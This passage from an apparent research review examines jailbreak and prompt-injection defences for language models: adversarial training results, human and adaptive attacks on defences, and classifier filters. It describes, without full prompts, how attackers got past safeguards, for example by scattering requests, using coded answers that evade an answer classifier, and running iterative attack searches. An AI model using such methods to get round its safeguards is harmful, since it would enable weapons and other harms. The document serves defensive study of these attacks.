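Adapting the attacks roughly tripled their success, but training on plain requests still gave substantial protection. The adaptive test did not include the version trained on three families, so nobody knows whether the extra families would have helped against an attacker who adapts to the defended model, where a difference would matter most.

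### Losses compared with specialists

Comparing the MixAT models with models trained on persuasion alone or on continuous attacks alone can directly test the trade-off prediction.

| Model | PAP, persuasion only | PAP, MixAT | GCG, continuous only | GCG, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
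| Mistral-7B | 10% | 7.5% | 37.5% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35% | 0% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

MixAT resisted persuasion better than the persuasion specialist on all six models. The specialist for Qwen2.5-32B clearly failed to resist persuasion, but MixAT also did better on the other five models. GCG's average success rate was 15.8% against continuous training alone and 15.4% against MixAT. MixAT did considerably worse than continuous training only on Llama-3-8B, where GCG succeeded on six more requests out of 40, a difference at the edge of what chance could produce.

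R2D2 is a true GCG specialist, unlike continuous training, which doesn't use suffixes. GCG never succeeded against R2D2 in the same test. On Zephyr-7B, GCG succeeded on only one request against MixAT with GCG, and persuasion attacks succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 65% against R2D2.

DAT's results look more like those of jointly trained image classifiers, which became slightly less robust to each attack but much more robust to the union of attacks. DAT trains on both diffusion prompts and continuous attacks, and Hu and colleagues also trained a model on each alone. Inpainting succeeded on 32% of requests against DAT and 23% against the model trained only on diffusion prompts. GCG succeeded on 8% against DAT and 4% against the model trained only on continuous attacks. With 100 requests, sampling error alone could account for either difference. At least one attack succeeded on 36% of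 requests against DAT, compared with 88% against each of the other two models.

The results of Obidov and colleagues show the clearest loss, which depends on the amount of training data. The table shows the share of attacks the models rejected, again averaged over five models.

| Test attack | 15 prompts, all from this family | 15 prompts, 5 from each family | 60 prompts, 20 from each family |
|---|---|---|---|
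| Plain requests | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 98.9% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| GCG | 98.1% | 97.6% | 99.4% |

With 15 harmful prompts in total, mixing the families lowered the rejection of handwritten jailbreaks by 10 points. A shortage of handwritten examples cannot be the only cause, because the version trained on plain requests had none and still rejected 94.4%. Two of the five models, DeepSeek-7B and OpenChat-3.5, account for nearly all the drop. With 20 prompts from each family, the drop almost disappeared. Mixing families can therefore weaken the defense against one of them when training is very short, but these results are not evidence that the effect persists with longer training.

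DualAT shows another loss of robustness that could be mistaken for a conflict between defenses. GCG's success rate rose from 10% to 30% as the share of persuasive rewrites in training rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Because the number of updates was fixed, each additional batch of rewrites replaced a batch of continuous attacks. MixAT, which applies the continuous attack in every batch, showed no such trend.

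There is therefore little direct evidence that making a language model more robust to one jailbreak family makes it less robust to another. The predicted trade-off may still exist, because most of these tests could not detect losses of around 5 points. But jointly trained language models often matched models trained against a single family, which is unexpected given the image results.

### Compute for each added family

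Adding persuasion to continuous training took little extra compute. Calls to another model for the persuasive rewrites cost less than a dollar per training run. On two processors, each update took about 32 seconds for CAT, 34 for persuasion alone and 48 for MixAT. MixAT's full run was shorter than CAT's (4 hours compared with 6 hours 40 minutes) only because it used 300 updates instead of 760.

Adding GCG was far more expensive. The table gives the training times that *MixAT* reports on the same hardware for each model.

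| Model | MixAT | MixAT with GCG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2 h 05 min | 16 h 00 min | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 h 40 min | 12 h 50 min | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 h 00 min | 24 h 15 min | 8.1 |

If a developer wants each of the seven attack methods to succeed on at most 5% of requests against Zephyr-7B, MixAT misses that target only on GCG. Adding GCG examples to the training met the target but took about 14 more hours. These made up a tenth of the harmful examples, and each had only 100 search steps instead of the 500 used in testing.

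The prediction about training compute holds here in a limited form. Compute rose with each kind of attack added to training, but one kind accounted for nearly all of the increase, so the number of families is a poor guide to the total. The first addition also brought most of the improvement: adding persuasion lowered the at-least-one rate on Zephyr-7B from 75% to 15%, and adding GCG lowered it to 7.5%, a difference of three requests. With AttentionSwitch, training on 30 fixed prompts takes about a minute on average, whichever families they come from, though any GCG suffixes among them still have to be generated.

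### Refusal of harmless requests

*MixAT* measured compliance with harmless XSTest requests for all six models. On average, the original models answered 98.1%, the persuasion specialists 86.6%, the continuous specialists 55.8% and the MixAT models 52.7%. Most of the over-refusal therefore came from training against continuous attacks, and adding a second kind of attack increased it only slightly.

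MixAT and continuous training refused harmless requests about equally often, so MixAT's much lower at-least-one rate is a real improvement in robustness. Its advantage over the persuasion specialists is harder to interpret because it also refused far more harmless requests than they did. On the two Qwen models and Llama-3-8B, MixAT refused more than half of the harmless requests.

The figures for a single model are noisy. Zephyr-7B answered 74% of harmless requests after MixAT training in the main test, but three training runs that differed only in random seed gave 62.8%, 74% and 88.4%. The setting in which every batch used persuasive rewrites still stands out, because the model answered 93.6% of harmless requests and had an at-least-one rate of 12.5%. However, it had never trained on plain harmful requests, and 7.5% of those succeeded.

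MixAT also made Qwen2.5-14B worse at conversation. Its MT-Bench score fell from 85.3 to 62.3 out of 100, while its MMLU score fell only from 77.7% to 75.6%. Developers can reduce this effect after training by scaling down MixAT's changes to the weights. Scaling factors between 0.5 and 1 kept Zephyr-7B fairly robust with little loss of ability.

Over-refusal depends more on the training method than on the number of jailbreak families used in training. Obidov and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of their five models on the same 30 prompts from three families. These models rejected 96.1% of attacks but answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless requests. AttentionSwitch, trained on the same prompts, rejected a similar share of attacks and answered 97.7% of the harmless requests.

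### Attacks that combine trained families

The combination prediction remains open, because none of these studies compared attacks that mix two trained families with the same number of attempts using the families separately. MixAT's advantage over DualAT shows that training on combinations improves resistance to attacks such as PAIR and TAP, but not whether a model trained with either method would withstand a persuasive rewrite with an optimised suffix attached.

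## New attacks after training and defences that are updated, 2024 to 2026

Sheshadri and colleagues jailbroke their own model by hand after latent adversarial training (LAT), but did not report how often those attempts succeeded. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) measured the success rate of human attacks against LAT, also on Llama-3-8B. Experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, chatted with the defended model over several turns.

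They tested three other defences in the same way. RR (representation rerouting), also called circuit breakers, disrupts the model's internal activations when the model starts to produce harmful content, which often turns the answer into gibberish. CYGNET is a closed-source defence with a similar mechanism. DERTA trains the model to refuse partway through an answer as well as at the start.

The red teamers worked on 240 *HarmBench* requests. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request, and up to three people tried the same request without sharing notes. A jailbreak counted only if the person who made it, another reviewer and an automatic judge all agreed that the answer was harmful.

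| Defence | Best single automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks | People, several turns | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt.

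Automated tests were a poor guide to how well the defences withstood human attack. CYGNET looked strongest under automated attack, yet people broke it more often than RR. RR and LAT were within two points of each other under the six automated attacks but 24 points apart under human attack. One red teamer reported that a tactic which had worked well on CYGNET almost always failed on LAT, but then found another that worked reliably on LAT.

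These results support the coverage prediction. Each automated attack used a single message, whereas more than 90% of the successful human conversations took several turns. The extra turns may explain only part of the gap, because the human attackers also used skill and creativity, and Li and colleagues did not test people limited to one message. The comparison also lacks an undefended model, so it does not show how much each defence reduced human success. The human success rates are, if anything, slightly too low, because the automatic judge rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had accepted.

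Some red teamers also complained of over-refusal. Certain trigger words could turn RR's answers into gibberish even in harmless conversations, and one person said they would not want to use any of the defended models.

Red teamers succeeded less often against a model from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge than they had against any defence in the table. They had no biology training and spent 240 hours trying to recover that knowledge, using 43 test questions. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined.

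### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks designed to defeat them. Two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and ten to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

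All the attacks followed the same loop.

1. Propose candidate attacks.
2. Try them on the defended system and score the results.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Use what worked to propose better candidates.

Another language model proposed the attacks on the jailbreak defences. It received the methods section of the paper that introduced each defence. It had five tries at each request in each of 32 sessions, and training then adjusted its weights to favour the attempts that scored well.

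On *HarmBench* requests, this attack succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which Li and colleagues call RR. It reached 98% against RPO, which adds optimised defensive text to the prompt, and GCG reached 96%.

The next table covers prompt injection on AgentDojo, a test in which models use software tools for office and travel tasks. The second column shows results for the fixed attack text that comes with the test. The adaptive search could make up to 800 attempts per task. The last column gives the median number of attempts before the first success, excluding tasks where the search never succeeded.

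| System | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| With Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| With Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| With PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| With Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| With Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| With MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| With PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 |
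| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to emphasise what the user wants. PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard are separate filters. MELON runs the task again with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions as before.

MetaSecAlign is the clearest case of false assurance. Its developers trained Llama-3.3 70B against injections written from templates. Training cut the success rate of the fixed attack from 35% to 5%, but it cut the success rate of the adaptive search only from 100% to 96%. Both attacks hide instructions in the same material and pursue the same goals, so most of the difference comes from the stronger search rather than a change of attack family. Training did make the attacker work harder, but it raised the median number of attempts only from 14 to 37.

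PIGuard resisted attack better than the other filters, but with it Gemini-2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. The attack's success also depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 75% of tasks without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break that model too.

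They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This compares many people with a single search run. Of the three participants who tried all 29, one did better than the search, with 75%, and two did worse.

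The experiments gave attackers some advantages they might not have against a deployed system. For example, the search received each filter's confidence score, which a real service could withhold. But the median number of attempts was only a few dozen, so it is hard to argue that such attacks take too many attempts to be realistic.

Like image researchers before them, Nasr and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed set of attacks fails under adaptive attack, and that only training that optimises new attacks as the model learns gives meaningful robustness, limited to the kinds of attack it uses. They did not test R2D2, CAT or MixAT, which do optimise attacks during training. The success of Inpainting against CAT and MixAT fits the conclusion that robustness is limited to the kinds of attack used in training.

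### Adversarial resilience

Dai, Xiang and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that a defence should include a way to update it, because nobody can anticipate every attack. They call their goal adversarial resilience.

Let $K(t)$ be the set of attack types that attackers know at time $t$, which never shrinks. Let $L(M,K)$ be the error of model $M$ under the attacks in $K$. A new attack type appears at time $t'$. A resilient defence meets four conditions.

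1. The model still resists old attacks: $L(M_{t'},K(t))\le\delta_k$ for every earlier time $t$.
2. It has some resistance to the new attack before any update: $L(M_{t'},K(t'))\le\delta_u$, where $\delta_u\ge\delta_k$.
3. It recovers quickly: $L(M_{t'+\Delta t},K(t'))\le\delta_k$.
4. Its error on unaltered inputs never exceeds $\delta_c$.

For a chat model, a developer might tolerate a success rate of 10% for known jailbreak families and 50% for a new one, and allow a day to bring the new family's rate down to 10%. If a new family succeeds on 40% of requests at first and on 8% the next day, the defence meets the conditions for new attacks. If the update also raises an older family's success rate from 9% to 15%, the defence fails because it has lost protection against that family.

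How demanding this is depends on how error is measured. Dai, Xiang and colleagues allow average error, union error or the error under the worst sequence of combined attacks, and consider the last two more realistic for security. Results from image classifiers suggest that, with a worst-case measure, $\delta_u$ would have to allow almost total failure.

Updating a deployed model is also harder than training one in the laboratory. The defender sees the attacked inputs but not the originals or their correct labels, and may have only a few examples of a new attack. An update can make the model less resistant to older attacks. Attackers who know the defender learns from incoming inputs can submit misleading ones to damage the next version, an attack called poisoning.

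Dai, Xiang and colleagues propose a simpler goal, continual adaptive robustness, which sets some of these problems aside. The defender still learns about attacks one after another, but learns the definition of each new type instead of only seeing examples. The defender can then generate labelled training examples, as image researchers did with noise and rotations. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues do this in their fine-tuning method, which they describe as the first dedicated defence for this setting.

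Full adversarial resilience requires a defence to recover within $\Delta t$ of attackers gaining a new attack. Continual adaptive robustness, the simpler goal, allows $\Delta t$ from when the defender learns of the attack, and until then the looser limit $\delta_u$ applies. The two deadlines are the same if a research group publishes the attack, because both sides learn of it together. But if an attacker discovers an attack and keeps it secret, a defence can satisfy continual adaptive robustness indefinitely while that attack still works.

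### Rapid response to a few observed jailbreaks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach for language models in *Rapid Response*. They updated a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the chat model, and left the chat model unchanged. Their defender sees only examples of new jailbreaks, as in full adversarial resilience.

The method has three steps.

1. Collect one or a few successful jailbreaks for each new strategy.
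2. Ask a language model to summarise the strategy of each example and write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The main experiment generated 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. Fine-tune the filter on the observed jailbreaks, the generated variants and ordinary prompts, then adjust its threshold to keep the original refusal rate.

The missing labels matter less here, because the researchers assume that a slower review can recognise harmful answers after users have received them.

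They tested the method on six strategies, including PAIR, encoded requests, a multi-turn attack and prompts filled with many examples of compliance. They measured the success of each strategy in its observed form and in a related form that was new to the filter, such as one with a different code or more examples of compliance. The test requests also differed from those in the observed jailbreaks.

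After an update on one example of each strategy, the filter cut the average success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the same attacks and more than 15 for the related ones. At those rates of reduction, a strategy that had succeeded on 50% of requests before the update would succeed on about 0.2% in the same form and 3.3% in the related form.

Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. Without them, attacks across both groups succeeded against the updated filter 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

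Peng and colleagues tried four other ways to use the same examples, such as writing text-matching rules or adding a defensive suffix to each prompt. The matching rules worked well against the same attacks but lost much more of their effect against related ones. Fine-tuning the filter worked best against both and hardly raised refusals of ordinary prompts. Those refusals may have stayed low partly because the training included ordinary prompts from the same collection as the test.

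These results suggest that adding a jailbreak family to a filter can take little compute. The filter learned all six strategies in one update, without a large loss on average. However, the main results are averages over strategies, so they could hide one that still works. They also don't show whether the filter keeps its older protection when new families arrive one at a time, which is where forgetting would appear.

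The related attacks were also chosen in advance, not designed to defeat the updated filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might find ways around it. There is reason to expect this, because the adaptive searches of Nasr and colleagues beat three of four filters at least 90% of the time on Gemini-2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues didn't retrain the filters after the first successful attacks, so their experiment doesn't measure how attackers would fare if the defender kept updating.

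### Filters trained from a written list of harms

Rapid response starts from jailbreaks that people have already used, whereas *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list, called a constitution, of the content that a model should and should not provide. Anthropic developed the method, and the first filters concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

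The list includes both harmful and harmless subjects. For chemical weapons, it lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful, and high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals as harmless. Developers can cover a new kind of harm by changing the list and generating more data.

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
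2. Other steps translate and paraphrase this material, vary the system prompt and apply known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques, including long and multi-turn ones.
4. The developers add a large pool of harmless conversations and fine-tune two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers.

The filters therefore train on many jailbreak families and combinations of them, while the harmful subject stays the same. *MixAT* and similar methods instead train the chat model itself.

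The answer classifier has to work while the chat model is still writing, since users have already read whatever it has sent. Its training loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}\bigl(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\bigr).$$

Here $t_{1:T'}$ is the first $T'$ tokens of an answer, and $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, which is larger when the classifier gives the correct label less probability. The classifier learns to predict from every partial answer whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the predicted probability of harm passes a threshold. The remaining term, weighted by $\lambda$, preserves the model's ability to predict the next token.

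Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all requests in a subject area. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten harmful questions. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total (90% interval 3,200 to 7,400). No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and none got more than six answers with about the same detail.

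One participant seemed to have succeeded, but a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. A well-trained filter can therefore fail because of the system around it.

The prototype refused many more harmless requests than a commercial service could accept. Sharma and colleagues then trained lighter classifiers for chemical weapons. In an automated test of held-out attacks, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute for answers. Human testers had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, not on this later version with the low refusal rate.

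### How attackers got past the first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks found in further testing at Anthropic. One kind got past the prompt classifier by scattering a harmful request through a longer harmless text and having the model put it back together. Another had the model answer in coded or figurative language, which the answer classifier did not flag because it checked the answer without the prompt that explained the code.

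Such attacks make the model less capable by varying amounts. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were concerned that attackers could find versions that preserve more of the model's ability.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To compare it with the earlier design, they paid people to find jailbreaks that got the model to answer eight questions about weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if the model answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

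| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Queries by red teamers | High-risk jailbreaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

Participants found four jailbreaks of the earlier design that got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and finding them took an average of 27 hours each. Participants found one such jailbreak of the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. The successful participants estimated these times themselves.

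The drop in the rate of discoveries is weak evidence for the exchange classifier, because the numbers are small. If the earlier design and the exchange classifier had the same true rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The attacks that defeated the earlier design are a better reason to prefer an exchange classifier, because they exploited information that the answer classifier lacked.

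The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the earlier pair. The two-stage system reduced the compute by checking all traffic with a small classifier and sending only the suspicious part, about 10%, to a larger one. With newer models and other improvements, it used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. High-risk jailbreaks of the two-stage system took 33 hours to find on average, and nobody in the bounty programme found one that got the model to answer every question in nearly full detail.

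However, expert red teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. This matters for interpreting all the other tests, because failing to find universal jailbreaks in a bounty programme does not mean there are none.

The most recent system in the paper reuses the chat model's own internal activations, which it has to compute anyway. A linear probe turns the activations $\psi_t$ at each token into a score and averages the scores over the last $M$ tokens during training:

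$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^{\top}\psi_{t-k}+b\right).$$

$W$ and $b$ are learned, and averaging prevents one unusual token from causing a whole answer to be flagged. The probe screens all traffic and sends what it flags to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier.

This system used over 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. It also had the lowest rate of high-risk discoveries and the longest time to the first discovery of any system tested. A better design can therefore both reduce over-refusal and improve robustness, at least for a narrow set of subjects.

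The hours needed to jailbreak these systems are not directly comparable with the 13 to 17 minutes in the study by Li and colleagues. Li's red teamers needed one harmful answer on subjects ranging from harassment to cybercrime. Anthropic's red teamers had to find one method that worked on most of a set of weapons questions, and the filters focused on weapons.

### Harms that happen before an update

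Whether updating a defence is enough to stop an attacker depends partly on how many answers the attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expertise needs reliable, detailed answers to most of the questions that come up in making a weapon. Suppose a person needs 200 such answers and gets five an hour. The work would take 40 hours, so an update that blocks the attack after 24 hours stops the person at 120 answers. At the same rate, a person who needs only one answer gets it in 12 minutes, well before the update.

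Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial harm. Tests for universal jailbreaks have a similar gap, because a jailbreak that counts as a failed attack in these tests could still give an expert the one piece of knowledge they lack. Red teamers did extract some harmful information from the first Constitutional Classifiers. When a single answer can cause substantial harm, protection depends on how well the model and its filters resist a new attack on first use, which is the second condition of adversarial resilience.

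Rapid response needs a review that recognises successful jailbreaks, and some may go unnoticed. Answers in coded language had already fooled a classifier that did not read the prompt, and if the review has the same weakness, no update will begin. Reviewing whole conversations reduces this risk. Peng and colleagues also recommend paying people to report jailbreaks, which works best if most people who find them mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. Updating therefore protects better against a jailbreak that many people share and repeat than against one that a careful attacker uses rarely and keeps secret.

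An update also has to reach the model the attacker is using. Anthropic can replace the filters around a model that runs on its own servers. Developers of open models such as Llama and Mistral can publish a better version or a new filter, but anyone who downloaded the old weights can keep using them without the new filter.

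## Where the comparison between image attacks and jailbreaks fails

The five predictions depend on an analogy between jailbreak families and perturbation types. Jailbreaks differ from image attacks in several ways that weaken some predictions and strengthen others.

### A safe answer to every request

An image classifier has no answer that is right for every picture. In the two-feature task, always answering $+1$ gives an error of 1/2, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier does better on average against both attackers. A language model, however, can block every jailbreak by refusing every request. Resisting one family of jailbreaks therefore cannot force a model to be vulnerable to another, so the impossibility proof does not apply to jailbreaks.

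The conflict returns when the evaluation also includes harmless requests. Suppose an attacker rewrites harmful requests until they read exactly like questions that ordinary users ask. If the model refuses 30% of these texts, it also refuses 30% of the ordinary users who ask the same questions, and the attack still succeeds 70% of the time.

More generally, let $D$ measure how far the disguised requests differ from the harmless ones, from 0 (the same texts in the same proportions) to 1 (no text in common). Whatever rule the model follows, the share of disguised requests it refuses can exceed the share of harmless requests it refuses by at most $D$. It follows that

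$$\text{attack success rate} + \text{over-refusal} \ge 1 - D.$$

At $D = 0$, the two errors average at least 50%, as in the theorem. At $D = 0.9$, they average at least 5%, so a model could in principle keep both at 5%.

A single jailbreak family is enough to cause this conflict between robustness and usefulness. Families conflict with one another only if defending against them uses up the same limited number of refusals. Suppose 1,000 harmless requests include 50 stories that read exactly like role-play jailbreaks and 50 foreign-language questions that read exactly like translation jailbreaks. The developer accepts 50 refusals of harmless requests. A role-play specialist can refuse all 50 stories, so role-play jailbreaks never succeed against it, and a translation specialist can do the same with the 50 questions. A joint model with the same limit could refuse half of each group, and both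 families would then succeed half the time. If the developer accepted 100 refusals, the joint model could match both specialists.

Attackers do find disguises of this kind. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful requests up to 25 times each. It usually tried removing the stated bad intent early on. In one case, it turned a request for help in hiding a dangerous plan into a general question about privacy technology. The target model's answer was still relevant to the original request but did not break the model's rules.

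Some over-refusal in practice, though, comes from training rather than from texts that are impossible to tell apart. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded it only for safe answers to harmful requests, it soon learned to refuse harmless ones as well. They then varied the share of harmful requests in training from 10% to 90%, and larger shares made the model safer but also more likely to refuse. Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous reduced the refusals without making the model less safe.

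The trade-off prediction therefore applies only among models with equal over-refusal, and only to attack families that have harmless look-alikes. In *MixAT*, adding a second kind of attack to training hardly increased over-refusal, so there was little trade-off of this kind between the families.

### One harmful answer behind many families

Robustness to different perturbation types can require different features, as in the two-feature task, but jailbreak families often have a common target. A role-play prompt, a translation and an optimised suffix may all be used to get the same set of instructions. If a model can recognise that the answer would be harmful, it could use that one feature against all three. Training on one family would then help against the others, contrary to both the trade-off and the coverage predictions.

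The behaviour of trained models partly supports this argument. AttentionSwitch, trained only on plain requests, gave substantial protection against several attack families. Cunningham and colleagues' probes of a model's internal activations also worked well against varied attacks, at least for weapons questions. But the persuasion specialist in *MixAT* was still easy to break with GCG suffixes. If a shared feature exists, training on one family does not reliably teach the model to use it.

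Kim and colleagues looked for such a feature in their models' internal representations. They reduced the representations of prompts with GCG suffixes and of harmless XSTest requests to points in two dimensions, then measured the gap between the two groups. The gap was widest in the model they had trained to reason about safety. It was present before the model began to reason, so the training had changed how the model represented the prompt itself.

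This is weak evidence that all jailbreak families share a feature, because the test included only one family. GCG suffixes look like gibberish and XSTest requests are ordinary sentences, so the gap between them may partly reflect strange text rather than harm. Reducing the representations to two dimensions can also distort distances. A better test would fit the dividing line on one family, then apply it to the other families and to harmless stories, translations and conversations in the same style as the attacks.

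Rando and colleagues discuss defences that find a direction in a model's representations signalling harmful behaviour and use it to block that behaviour in every context. They point out that researchers once detected adversarial images in similar ways, until newer attacks evaded the detectors. Circuit Breakers, a defence of this general kind, failed completely against the adaptive attack of Nasr and colleagues. If a defence relies on one shared feature, an attack that suppresses that feature also removes the protection against every family of attacks at once.

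### No fixed list of families

Tramèr and Boneh could define the union of their attacks exactly, because each perturbation type was a set of allowed changes with a fixed budget. These budgets also gave image researchers a minimum standard. A classifier that fails against faint noise is not robust, though one that passes may still fail against other attacks. Rando and colleagues note that jailbreak research has no comparable standard, and that it is unclear which inputs should count as attacks. If an attacker supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the attack has exposed no new weakness. Attackers who have a model's weights can also fine-tune it or remove parts of it, and no list of prompts covers those attacks.

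A developer can usually tell whether a particular rewording leaves a request harmful, but cannot search all possible rewordings in advance. As Zaremba and colleagues describe, developers therefore train on the attacks they know, and attackers look for new ones. This strengthens the coverage prediction, and it makes the rate at which at least one tested attack succeeds only a minimum for what an attacker can achieve.

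The number of families also depends on how researchers group attacks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) treats fictional framing, stories with a buried request and assigned personas as three families, but another researcher might call them all role-play. A developer who trains on all three has added either one family or three, so the prediction that compute rises with the number of families has no definite meaning until someone fixes the list. Measuring compute for each attack method avoids this problem.

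Attack families also overlap. Zaremba and colleagues had one set of harmful requests in ordinary wording and another in the past tense. This distinction disappeared when a language model wrote the attacks, because the model could use the past tense itself. Similarly, a persona inside a story could count as a mixture of two trained families or as a standard example of one. The combination prediction is therefore easiest to test with clearly different methods, such as an optimised suffix added to a persuasive rewrite.

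A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a small rotation, but rewording a harmful request can change its meaning, removing the harm along with whatever triggered the refusal. Testers then have to decide whether the model's answer still serves the original purpose, and they often disagree.

### Reasoning about the request

A standard image classifier processes a picture once and outputs a label. Many language models can write out their reasoning before answering, which may help them detect a harmful request disguised as a story or instructions on a web page that they should ignore. This might protect them from attacks that were not in their training data.

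Zaremba and colleagues tested the idea on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, by varying how much computation the models spent on reasoning. They did no adversarial training for these tests. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, one more than the correct result, or seven times the correct result. For a given attack strength, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. It also fell to zero in most settings where the attacker planted instructions on a web page.

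People also found the models harder to attack. Forty red teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The researchers then tried the prompts that succeeded at each level on the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
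| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest reasoning level roughly doubled the number of attempts, but the red teamers still collected all 20 successful prompts they wanted at every level. Reasoning beyond the third level made almost no difference against prompts collected at other levels.

The benefit of more reasoning was much less clear for disguised harmful requests. At every level of reasoning, the attacking language model succeeded within a few attempts when it could rephrase the requests freely. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grader counting answers as successful attacks even when the target model's rules allowed them. If they are right, more reasoning cannot help, because the model followed its rules correctly and the problem is in the rules.

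Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same split in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, but Qwen3-8B still refused about 70% of harmful requests. The prompt specified what to ignore in the first test, whereas the model had to decide for itself what was harmful in the second.

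Longer reasoning can also do damage if the attacker can read it. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, the probability that a chain of $L$ tokens reveals something is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With a per-token risk of $p = 0.0001$, the cumulative risk is 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000. Real risks vary from token to token, but the measurements moved in the predicted direction. When Wu and colleagues graded the reasoning instead of the final answer, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning grew longer. Hiding the reasoning does not remove the danger if the model can use tools while it reasons, because it may take a harmful action before giving its final answer.

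Kim and colleagues went further and trained a model to reason about safety. Their method, TARS, works as follows.

1. Fine-tune the model lightly on about 3,600 examples of reasoning that a larger model wrote in response to harmful requests.
2. Collect 2,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, including harmful requests, ordinary requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous.
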